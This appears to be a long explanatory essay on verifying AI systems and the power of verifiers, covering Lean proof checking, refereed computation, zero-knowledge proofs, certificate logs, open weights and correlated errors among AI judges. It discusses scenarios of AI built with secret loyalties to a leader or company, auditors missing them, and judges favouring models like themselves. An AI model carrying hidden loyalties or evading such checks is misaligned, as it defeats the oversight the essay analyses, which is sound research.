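### The two kinds of power compared

Concentrated capability lets an actor do things, while concentrated verification lets it stop or delay what others do. This distinction explains most of the differences below.

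| | Concentrated capability | Concentrated verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the actor holds | The best models and the computing power to run many copies | Access, expertise, tools and the recognised standing to approve |
| How the actor uses it | Outproduces, outwits or overpowers others | Refuses, delays or sets conditions |
| Whose consent it needs | Customers, investors and governments at first; perhaps nobody's later | That of lawmakers, courts and the people who rely on its findings, throughout |
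| How visible it is | Others can see the products but may not know about unreleased models or secret loyalties | Others can usually see the approval rule but may not see favours traded for approval |
| How the actor loses it | Rivals copy it or catch up, a government steps in, or its AI disobeys | It misses a serious fault, a rival verifier wins acceptance, or the rule changes |
| What would limit it | Wider access to AI and computing power, audits, and AI trained to obey the law | Published criteria, appeals, liability and a choice of verifiers |

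The most important difference is that a verifier's power depends on the consent of others. A legislature could quickly end that power by repealing the rule that requires the verifier's approval, though it may hesitate if nobody else can do the checking. It could not end a developer's lead in capability the same way. Concentrated capability is therefore more frightening at the extreme, but an actor can do a great deal of harm without reaching that extreme.

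### Four ways the world could go

The most dangerous case on both views would be one developer far ahead of the rest and a single verifier. The bank has only one supplier worth using, and one body decides whether the product is safe. If that body belongs to the supplier, the bank has to take the supplier's word for everything. An independent agency could do better, but only while it understood the models and could enforce its decisions. 80,000 Hours describes a similar fictional future, in which AI from two companies drafts most government proposals, evaluates the options and filters what officials read. Less advanced models cannot detect bias in this AI's work, and the public's own AI advisers mostly come from the same two companies.

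**One developer far ahead, many verifiers.** The bank still has one serious supplier, but it can hire any of a dozen firms to examine the product. On the verification view this is fairly safe, because no single firm can delay the bank, and the supplier would have to deceive or pressure all twelve to hide a fault. On the capability view it is almost as bad as having one verifier. Twelve auditors with weaker AI might all miss the same secret loyalty, and if they borrowed the supplier's best model, they would all depend on the supplier.

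Verification would most clearly be a power of its own if there were many developers and only one verifier. Suppose a bank can choose among ten good AI suppliers but can install only what one agency approves. The agency could favour one supplier or make demands of all ten, and the suppliers might compete for its approval instead of resisting together. On the capability view, this case is less alarming because no developer can overpower the rest.

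But in one of Hadshar's scenarios, a head of state fills the government and armed forces with AI that is personally loyal to them. Hadshar says this could happen even if several equally capable companies were competing to supply the AI. If the head of state also controlled the verification agency, the agency could approve only systems with that loyalty. Hadshar also acknowledges that auditors who find every secret loyalty might stop a company from staging a coup, but might also remove the company's means of disabling its systems when a government abuses them.

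**With many developers and many verifiers**, the bank can change suppliers or auditors whenever it likes, so neither has much power over it. On both views, power would be least concentrated in this outcome, although executives of several leading companies could still act together. 80,000 Hours notes two other dangers: competing developers may cut corners on safety, and more people would have access to AI that could help make a biological weapon. Good verification could reduce both risks, but having many verifiers does not guarantee that any of them is good.

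The two views disagree most about whether one dominant developer would be worse than one dominant verifier, and the answer depends on how big a lead a developer can get and keep. According to an OECD policy brief, the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run, has been dynamic over the past three years, but structural risks to competition persist elsewhere in the AI supply chain. If developers keep catching up with one another, a single required verifier is the more immediate worry. But three years of competition are weak evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

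## The case that verification can be spread among many

A verifier has power over other people mainly because they cannot do its check themselves. But some checks give the same result whoever runs them, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check. If the important checks on AI worked this way, it would matter much less who did them first. Distributed verification aims to let many independent parties run such checks. Computer scientists have developed several methods for this, some long before AI agents existed, but each still requires users to trust something.

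### Proofs that a small program can check

Suppose the bank wants to be certain its new payments code never pays the same invoice twice. Tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. A mathematical proof could cover every situation, but people miss gaps in long proofs. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, about software as well as mathematics, in enough detail that a computer can check each step. For example, slides from Lean (2026) include a theorem that decompressing the output of a compression program gives back the original data, provided the data is within a size limit.

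The user supplies a precise statement of the theorem, a proof, and the definitions and earlier results that both rely on. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, and accepts or rejects the proof. The user can also print a list of the axioms the proof uses, which reveals any step the author left unfinished. Nobody has to trust the author, because the kernel checks the proof regardless of who or what produced it. According to the Lean manual, bugs in the tools that find proofs do not threaten the result for the same reason.

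This has become important because AI now writes proofs that few people could check by reading. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2-by-2 table with top row *a*, *b* and bottom row *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each written out in full is a sum of more than two quintillion products. Shortcuts can compute the determinant in a few thousand operations, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

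The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table using addition and multiplication takes at least about 2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c*. A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^5, equals 2^(5 × log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*. The number of operations therefore grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, as Valiant conjectured.

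Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes a 70-page paper with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean. No mathematician had read the proof through when Anthropic posted it. Other researchers would usually have waited for experts to read it before building on it, but they could run the kernel on the Lean version instead. OpenAI released its own proof, also with a Lean version, later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this kind of certification well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

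A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from earlier that month, bears more directly on the argument about capability. The conjecture concerns formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value stays between 0 and 1. If the value of such a formula varies appreciably, then at least one input must have an appreciable influence on it, however many inputs there are. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that quantum computers therefore have no dramatic advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's research system found the proof using an Anthropic model that is not available to the public. PSI published the Lean code, so people without access to the model can check the proof. Rose Hadshar's worry that only a leading supplier's AI could vet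 the supplier's other AI does not apply to work that comes with a proof that others can check in this way.

Catalini and colleagues argue that verification will stay scarce, but even they list mathematical proofs among the areas where checking an answer is much easier than understanding how the machine reached it. How much this helps the bank depends on what it can state formally. A rule such as "never pay the same invoice twice" looks feasible to formalize, while "lend only to people who will repay" does not.

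### What users of Lean still have to trust

The user has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The attempt looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that made the statement true but trivial would be worse, since the kernel would accept the proof.

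A short statement is easy to inspect, but about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means in one formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The code released with a paper may also leave out its main theorem. This was true of about 38 of the 290 mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, though OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. The specification gap, the difference between the property checked and the property people cared about, is likely to be wider in ordinary software.

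The kernel may also have a bug. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. It was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check that nanoda performed, and the proof contained an expression that an old version of nanoda wrongly let through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would presumably have caught the error.

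Before that explanation appeared, Paulson (2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*) took the episode as evidence against relying on a second checker. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and likened the practice to towing a spare car that also fails to start. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes, and that nanoda caught all of them. This is decent evidence that a second checker helps against somebody looking for bugs to exploit, but weaker evidence about honest mistakes, which may be what Paulson had in mind.

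The general remedy is to use several checkers that share as little as possible. *What is the kernel?* points out that Lean's kernel is small enough for other people to write their own. A public test site run by Lean scores rival checkers on valid and invalid proofs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced that users could run four additional kernels with a single command. Claude wrote one of them, under close human supervision, along with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. The official kernel checked that proof, so the two are not fully independent. Another of the four, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developer had copied that part of the design.

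Repeating the check can also take a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at it, the author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It is a little awkward for a sceptic to rely on the company whose work is in question, but anyone with some money could rent a similar machine. De Moura warns that independent kernels cannot yet handle the largest proofs. They handle smaller ones easily. One of the new kernels checks Lean's main mathematics library, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds.

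### Settling a dispute by halving

Most AI output does not come with a proof, and often a customer only wants to know whether a supplier ran the program it promised to run. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to run its fraud model over each night's payments. The firm could run a smaller model to save money and hope the bank won't notice. The bank could check by repeating the whole calculation, but then it would not need the firm.

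In 2011, Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described refereed computation, a solution that needs less computing power. A bank, for example, gives the same program and data to two firms. If they report the same result, the bank accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds out which of them is wrong while doing very little of the calculation.

Suppose both firms run a calculation of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps from the same data and get different results. The referee asks each firm for a fingerprint of its computer's memory at step 524,288, halfway through. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from data, and in practice nobody can find two different sets of data with the same code. If the fingerprints match, the referee searches the second half of the calculation; otherwise it searches the first. Each round halves the stretch in dispute, so after 20 rounds a single step is left.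 The firms agree on the memory before that step but disagree on the memory after it, so the referee runs the step and sees who is wrong. A calculation a thousand times as long would need only ten more rounds.

The referee does not need a copy of the memory either. Each firm builds a Merkle tree by splitting its memory into small blocks, hashing each block, and then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains. To show what a block contained, the firm hands over the block and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, about 20 hashes for a million blocks. If the firm changed the block, the hashes would no longer produce the fingerprint it had already given.

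The bank gets the correct result as long as at least one firm is honest. This holds even if nine out of ten firms lie, because the referee can compare them in pairs and discard the loser each time. Unlike a vote, the method doesn't need an honest majority. The referee has little room to cheat, since anyone can rerun the one step it ran. But the honest firm has to do the full calculation, and it might be tempted to save money by copying another firm's answer.

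The honest firm must also be allowed to object. Arbitrum, a payment and trading network built on the Ethereum blockchain, settles disputes by this kind of halving, but until 2025 only firms on an approved list could raise a dispute. Users therefore had to trust that at least one firm on the list was honest.

Two honest firms can run the same AI calculation and get different results, because computers round numbers as they go and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the firms' fingerprints might stop matching at the first large sum. Verde, a system the company Gensyn described in 2025, avoids this by fixing the order of operations, which slows the calculation somewhat.

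A positive result shows only that the firm ran the agreed program on the agreed data. If the fraud model is bad, both firms will report the same bad answers. Both firms also need a copy of the model, and a developer that sells access to a valuable model will not want to give its weights to another company.

### Proving which model ran without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody show that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. To use one, an AI developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. When a bank sends a question, the developer returns an answer with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, and the bank learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

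To make the proof, the developer turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations that all hold only if the model performed every step correctly. It then proves that it knows weights that fit both the equations and the published fingerprint. Others can check this proof without redoing the calculation, and a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s illustrates how. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables, *A* and *B*, in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. If somebody claims that the product is *C*, a checker can pick a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, this comparison exposes the error at least half the time, and after 20 random columns the chance of missing it is less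 than one in a million. The proof systems for AI use more elaborate versions of this idea and also keep the weights secret.

A proof takes little computing power to check but much more to produce. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in under 15 minutes on a single graphics chip, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If such a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, each proof costs about 50 cents. Newer systems have probably lowered the cost, but leading models have also grown, and some open models released since then have hundreds of billions of parameters.

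At 50 cents each, proofs for a million payments a day would cost the bank half a million dollars a day. It could ask for only a sample. Suppose the supplier records a fingerprint of every answer, and the bank afterwards picks 100 answers at random and asks for proofs, which would cost $50. If the supplier had used a cheaper model for 5% of the payments, the chance that the sample would include none of those payments is about 0.6%. The supplier must not know in advance which answers the bank will pick, or it could run the right model for only those.

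*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that such methods should change how people treat secrecy. If a check would demonstrably reveal nothing that a company or government has a right to hide, refusing it is "a confession". One example is a cloud provider that claims not to train AI on its customers' data. A machine with access to the training data and saved copies of the model could confirm the claim without revealing anything else. But the essay concedes that zero-knowledge proofs are ready only where the secret data is small, a program can interpret it, and someone has already authenticated it. A commenter doubts that the cloud example is practical, because the proof would have to cover far too much data. Until somebody builds a check that works at that scale, a provider that refuses may be right that the check isn't feasible.

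The authenticity condition is the hardest to meet with mathematics alone. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* also describes a physical version, which researchers at Princeton demonstrated in 2014. An inspector passes neutrons through a trusted nuclear warhead and one a country proposes to dismantle, and learns whether the two match without learning how either is built. Somebody still has to be sure that the trusted warhead is real. A fingerprint of a model's weights has the same weakness. The bank can be certain that the model behind the fingerprint produced the answer, but it needs other evidence that this is the model the auditors examined, or that it is any good.

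Catalini and colleagues expect these methods to matter a great deal commercially. They count tracing an output's origin as part of the cost to verify. If signatures, tamper-evident logs and similar records reduce that cost enough, more tasks fall within the checking budget and the verifiable share rises. This seems right for tasks where the main doubt is the output's origin. Such records would do little for the bank's loan code, because knowing exactly which model wrote it does not shorten the three years before bad loans come to light.

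### Public logs and the browser makers

Web browsers have relied on certificates for decades, and their history shows what public records can achieve. When a customer visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the site belongs to the bank. A company called a certificate authority checks this and signs a certificate that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. Browsers accept certificates from dozens of authorities, and traditionally any of them could vouch for any site. Having many verifiers made the system weaker, because an attacker could choose the one with the poorest security.

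In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and many other sites. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar found the intrusion in July but did not make it public. The attack came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which contained a list of the correct keys for Google's own sites. Most sites lacked this protection. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

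Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, which they published as a standard in 2013. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Chrome has required receipts for all new certificates since 2018. Each log is a Merkle tree, so its operator needs only about 30 hashes to prove that a log of a billion certificates contains a particular one. A similarly short proof shows that a new version of the log contains everything in the old one. The bank can watch the logs for certificates in its name and raise the alarm if it finds one it did not request.

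A log makes a false certificate very hard to use in secret, though it does not prevent one from being issued. This works only if somebody is watching the log and its operator shows everyone the same version. Watchers can detect an operator who shows different versions by comparing the top fingerprints they have received. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* notes that Apple and Signal use similar logs so that a user's phone can detect when somebody has secretly replaced a contact's encryption key.

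A log of this kind could help with audits that go out of date. If AI developers had to record the fingerprint of every model they put into service, the bank's supplier could not quietly install a new version the day after the tests. The bank would compare the model in service with the one named in the audit report, perhaps using the cryptographic proofs described above, but it could not learn from the log whether the new version was worse.

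The logs let anyone notice misconduct, but browser makers kept the power to punish it. In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. After further lapses, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would gradually stop accepting Symantec's existing certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business. Website owners who thought this unfair could do little about it, since most visitors used Chrome. Browser makers also decide which logs their browsers accept.

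Web users have probably benefited from this power on the whole, because browser makers acted against careless authorities faster than courts or regulators would have. But Google ran the most popular browser, helped design the logs, and owned some of the most valuable sites that the certificates protected. An AI company in a similar position might set the rules for certificates that its competitors needed.

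### Open weights

A developer can also publish the model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, alter it or study its internal workings without relying on the developer's description. Unlike checking a Lean proof, this testing does not end in acceptance or rejection. When two testers disagree about whether a model is safe, no referee can narrow the dispute to a single step.

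Catalini and colleagues represent the benefit with a simple sum:

*total oversight = the firm's own oversight + openness × the public's oversight*

Openness runs from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open). In an invented example where a firm has the equivalent of 50 expert testers and the outside world has 1,000, total oversight is 50 when openness is 0, 150 when it is 0.1, and 1,050 when it is 1. The sum probably exaggerates the benefit, because the outsiders will repeat much of one another's work and many will lack the hardware to test a large model properly.

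According to Catalini and colleagues, openness adds checkers in two ways. First, researchers around the world can attack the model, study how it works and repeat one another's safety tests, so a developer's claims no longer rest on its word alone. Second, people use the model in more varied settings. A hospital in Brazil and a bank in Germany will use the same model under different rules and in different languages, and will find faults that the developer's own customers never would. The bank might learn from a smaller lender's published account of how the model misread a payment instruction, even though neither set out to audit the model.

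Catalini and colleagues also weigh the risk of misuse, because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it to cause harm. They think critics overstate the difference this makes, because users have found it extremely easy to bypass closed models' safeguards with prompts, and can also train copies on a closed model's answers. They accept that openness may make the worst outcomes more extreme, but expect it to reduce the average harm because defenders find and fix faults sooner. The balance depends on whether wider access helps attackers or defenders more. They call this an empirical question, but think it counts in favour of openness that the large majority of users act in good faith.

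That last step does not follow, because even if most users act in good faith, one attacker might do more damage than thousands of careful users can prevent, for example with a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model can also block an account or repair a safeguard that people have learned to evade, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The argument for scrutiny is more convincing for models whose worst misuse is bad but limited, which probably include most models a bank would use to write code.

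Open weights do not include the training data, where traces of a secret loyalty might be easiest to find. A developer that publishes one model may also keep a more capable one that outsiders cannot examine.

### Repeating a check and deciding what counts

Suppose a supplier offers a bank payments code with a Lean proof that the code never pays an invoice twice. The bank, its rivals, a journalist and the regulator can each check the proof by running Lean's kernel, without having to trust one another. Because anyone can repeat the check in an afternoon, a verifier loses much of its power to delay and would find it difficult to lie about the result.

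Somebody still has to choose the criteria. The regulator might decide that paying an invoice twice matters little and demand instead a proof that the code never sends money to a country under sanctions. If the supplier cannot formalise that rule, its existing proof will not help. Whoever writes the theorem that every supplier must prove has much the same influence as the author of a benchmark, however many people can check the proofs.

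Access can also remain limited to a few parties. Narrowing a dispute by repeated halving works only for parties who have the program, the data and permission to object. Zero-knowledge proofs ease this by letting outsiders check a secret model, but the developer chooses which statements to prove unless a customer or a law requires others. For example, if nobody can make a developer prove that it left its customers' data out of training, it can prove only statements that are less awkward for it.

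Finally, somebody decides whether the result has any effect. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof, some 17 million lines of Lean, has passed independent formal checks, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize, has not yet recognized it. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, but only the institute can award the prize. The bank's regulator would have similar power if it accepted certificates only from auditors on its own list. It could turn away a supplier whose proof everyone else had checked, though it could not plausibly claim that the proof was faulty.

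## The case that distributed verification is costly or unreliable

Even if anybody can repeat a check on the bank's payments code, independent checkers may skip the work when it doesn't pay, and those who do it may all miss the same fault. They may also check the wrong statement, or leak secrets they need to see. Each problem has a partial remedy, but most remedies cost money or bring back somebody everyone has to trust.

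### Skipped checks

Suppose the bank offers $1,000 to the first outsider who finds a fault in a change, and it costs an outsider $10 to check one. Whether anyone bothers depends on how many changes are faulty:

*checking pays only if p × r > c*

Suppose a bank pays checkers $1,000 for each fault they find in a supplier's changes, and each check costs them $10. Checkers lose money on average once fewer than 1% of changes are faulty, so they stop checking when the supplier does good work. A supplier that notices this can cut corners until faults rise above 1% and the checkers return. Raising the reward to $10,000 would lower the threshold to 0.1%, but at either threshold the bank would pay an average of $10 per change, the full cost of a check.

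Adding checkers weakens each one's incentive to check. If five outsiders check the same change and each is equally likely to report the fault first, each earns a fifth as much on average. Checking then loses money when the chance of a fault is below 5%.

Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in their work on cryptocurrencies. Jain, Saxena and colleagues (2016), in *How to verify computation with a rational network*, explain how it arose on Ethereum, where computers called miners competed to add blocks of transactions to a shared record. A miner earned money for adding a block but nothing for checking other miners' transactions, and a slow check put it behind its competitors. Skipping the check was also risky because, as *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) points out, a miner that built on an invalid block would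 lose its own reward if others noticed. Whether a miner did better by checking therefore depended on what the other miners did.

In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame the verifier's dilemma for a split in Bitcoin's record that temporarily disrupted the network in July 2015. Many miners had built on an invalid block without checking it.

Their remedy is a market for computation called TrueBit. They argue that paying people for every check would attract checkers without giving them any reason to look closely, while paying only for errors would fail when errors are rare. TrueBit therefore makes the worker submit a wrong answer about once in every 1,000 tasks, and a checker who spots it wins a jackpot. Checkers can't tell which tasks these are, so they have a reason to check them all. If a check costs $10, the jackpot has to be at least $10,000.

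Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would have to pay an extra 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a $10 computation would cost between $60 and $510. One reason is that the jackpot shrinks when several people claim it, and another is that people may want higher pay if it is irregular. This is the designers' own estimate for a market of anonymous strangers. They expect that experiments would be needed to find the right figure.

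The bank could probably do this much more cheaply because it knows who its reviewers are. It could plant ten known faults among the week's changes. A firm that reads only half the changes has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding all ten, so the bank would soon catch it. The bank would have to write ten realistic faults a week and make sure none went into service, which should cost little compared with the review. But everyone else has to trust whoever plants the faults not to tip off a favoured firm. TrueBit uses random numbers to avoid relying on such a person. Even so, its designers call the attraction of planted errors its "Achilles' heel", because people will look for ways to win the jackpot without checking anything.

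The dilemma hardly matters when a check takes almost no computation, such as running Lean's kernel on a short proof. It matters much more for refereed computation, where an honest firm has to repeat the whole calculation. Jain and colleagues assume that the network has enough people willing and able to check each answer. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to count on even one such volunteer in a large public system. The bank is in a better position because it stands to lose money and can hire a checker itself.

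### Checkers who miss the same faults

Suppose the bank hires five checkers who each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, all five will miss the same fault about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If they all miss the same faults, the group will still miss 20%, and four of the checkers add nothing. The real figure depends on correlated error, the tendency of different checkers to miss the same faults.

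A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*effective number of checkers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Here n is the number of checkers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. A thousand would be equivalent to less than 1.7, because the result can't exceed 1 ÷ ρ. The formula describes averaged judgments, such as a panel's mean score. It doesn't give the chance that every checker misses a fault, which matters more to the bank if a single objection can stop a change.

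For two checkers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give that chance as:

*chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))*

If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they jointly miss 13.6% of faults, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The second checker then catches only about a third of what the first one misses.

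*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of how similar language models' errors are. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Any two good models will agree on many correct answers, so for the multiple-choice questions they looked only at cases where both models were wrong. In those cases, pairs of models on Helm gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace the figures were 42% and 13%.

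Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. These figures cover only cases where both models are wrong, so the bank can't use them to estimate how often that will happen.

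Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

*similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

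With this measure, Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour models like themselves. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's, so the bank would choose the worse model if it relied on that judge.

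In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them together can still miss fewer faults. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults with a correlation of 0.3, the formula for two checkers gives a joint miss rate of 8.8%. If better models each miss only 5% but their correlation is 0.6, they jointly miss 3.1%. The bank is better off, although the second checker now catches 38% of what the first one misses instead of 56%.

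### What a panel is worth

Several studies from 2026 tested panels of AI judges. In one, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another. The test had 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel.

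A larger panel does not seem to help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were still worth only about two votes on similar tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem in a professional subject, where the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%.

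But a majority vote may be a poor way to use a panel. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and wrong on 29 of those. Suppose the bank accepted only unanimous verdicts and sent everything else to a person who was always right. It would end up with 29 errors instead of the majority's 280, but the person would have to decide 681 items. The Colombian test supports the same conclusion, since at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. Many checkers therefore help a lot if one dissenter can force a closer look and settling the disagreement takes little work. A referee can settle a disagreement over a calculation by running a single step, but a disagreement over the bank's lending rules would take up an expert's time.

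The bank could also choose its panel more carefully. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised the panels' diversity, measured as an effective number of human judges, by 25 to 56%, and their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The replacements were individually weaker, but the strong judges they replaced had largely duplicated one another. Finding these swaps required human answers to the same questions, so the bank would need a good supply of changes whose faults it already knew.

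Simply buying checkers from different companies is less reliable. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the bank would do better to test checkers together than to choose them by maker.

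Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. Two checkers each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. The test can't expose checkers that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

All these studies concern language models, mostly on questions with a few fixed answers. On a panel of an engineer, a set of automatic tests and a proof checker, the errors would probably be much less alike. People repeat one another's mistakes too, although Kohli estimates that human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of questions, well above the models.

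### Checking the wrong statement

Suppose a supplier proves that its code never pays the same invoice twice, but the proof treats two invoices as the same only if their numbers match. A builder whose payment is late resends the invoice under a new number, and the bank pays both. The proof is still valid. This is the specification gap, and adding checkers does not close it if they all check the same statement.

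In one example from AI-assisted mathematics, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, a Lean version of Problem 124 from a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. This was in November 2025, and Aristotle found a proof within hours. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for somebody who knew the problem to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle had solved this weaker version. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement matched the website's wording, and he may well be right, because the fault was in the wording.

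Problem 728 on the same website was too vague for anyone to be sure what Erdős meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an early machine-checked proof settled one reading, but it wasn't clear that this was the intended one. Aristotle produced another proof in January 2026, and mathematicians then accepted the problem as solved.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides the best evidence on how often formal statements differ from the problems they are meant to express. It describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean. The collection's maintainers have corrected 291 faulty statements. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match the intended meaning of their source. Seven of those were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

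One corrected definition shows how small these mistakes can be. A contributor wanted to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1. In Lean, every polynomial also has a coefficient of zero for each higher power of *x*, and zero is even. No polynomial therefore met the definition, so any statement about all such polynomials would have been trivially true.

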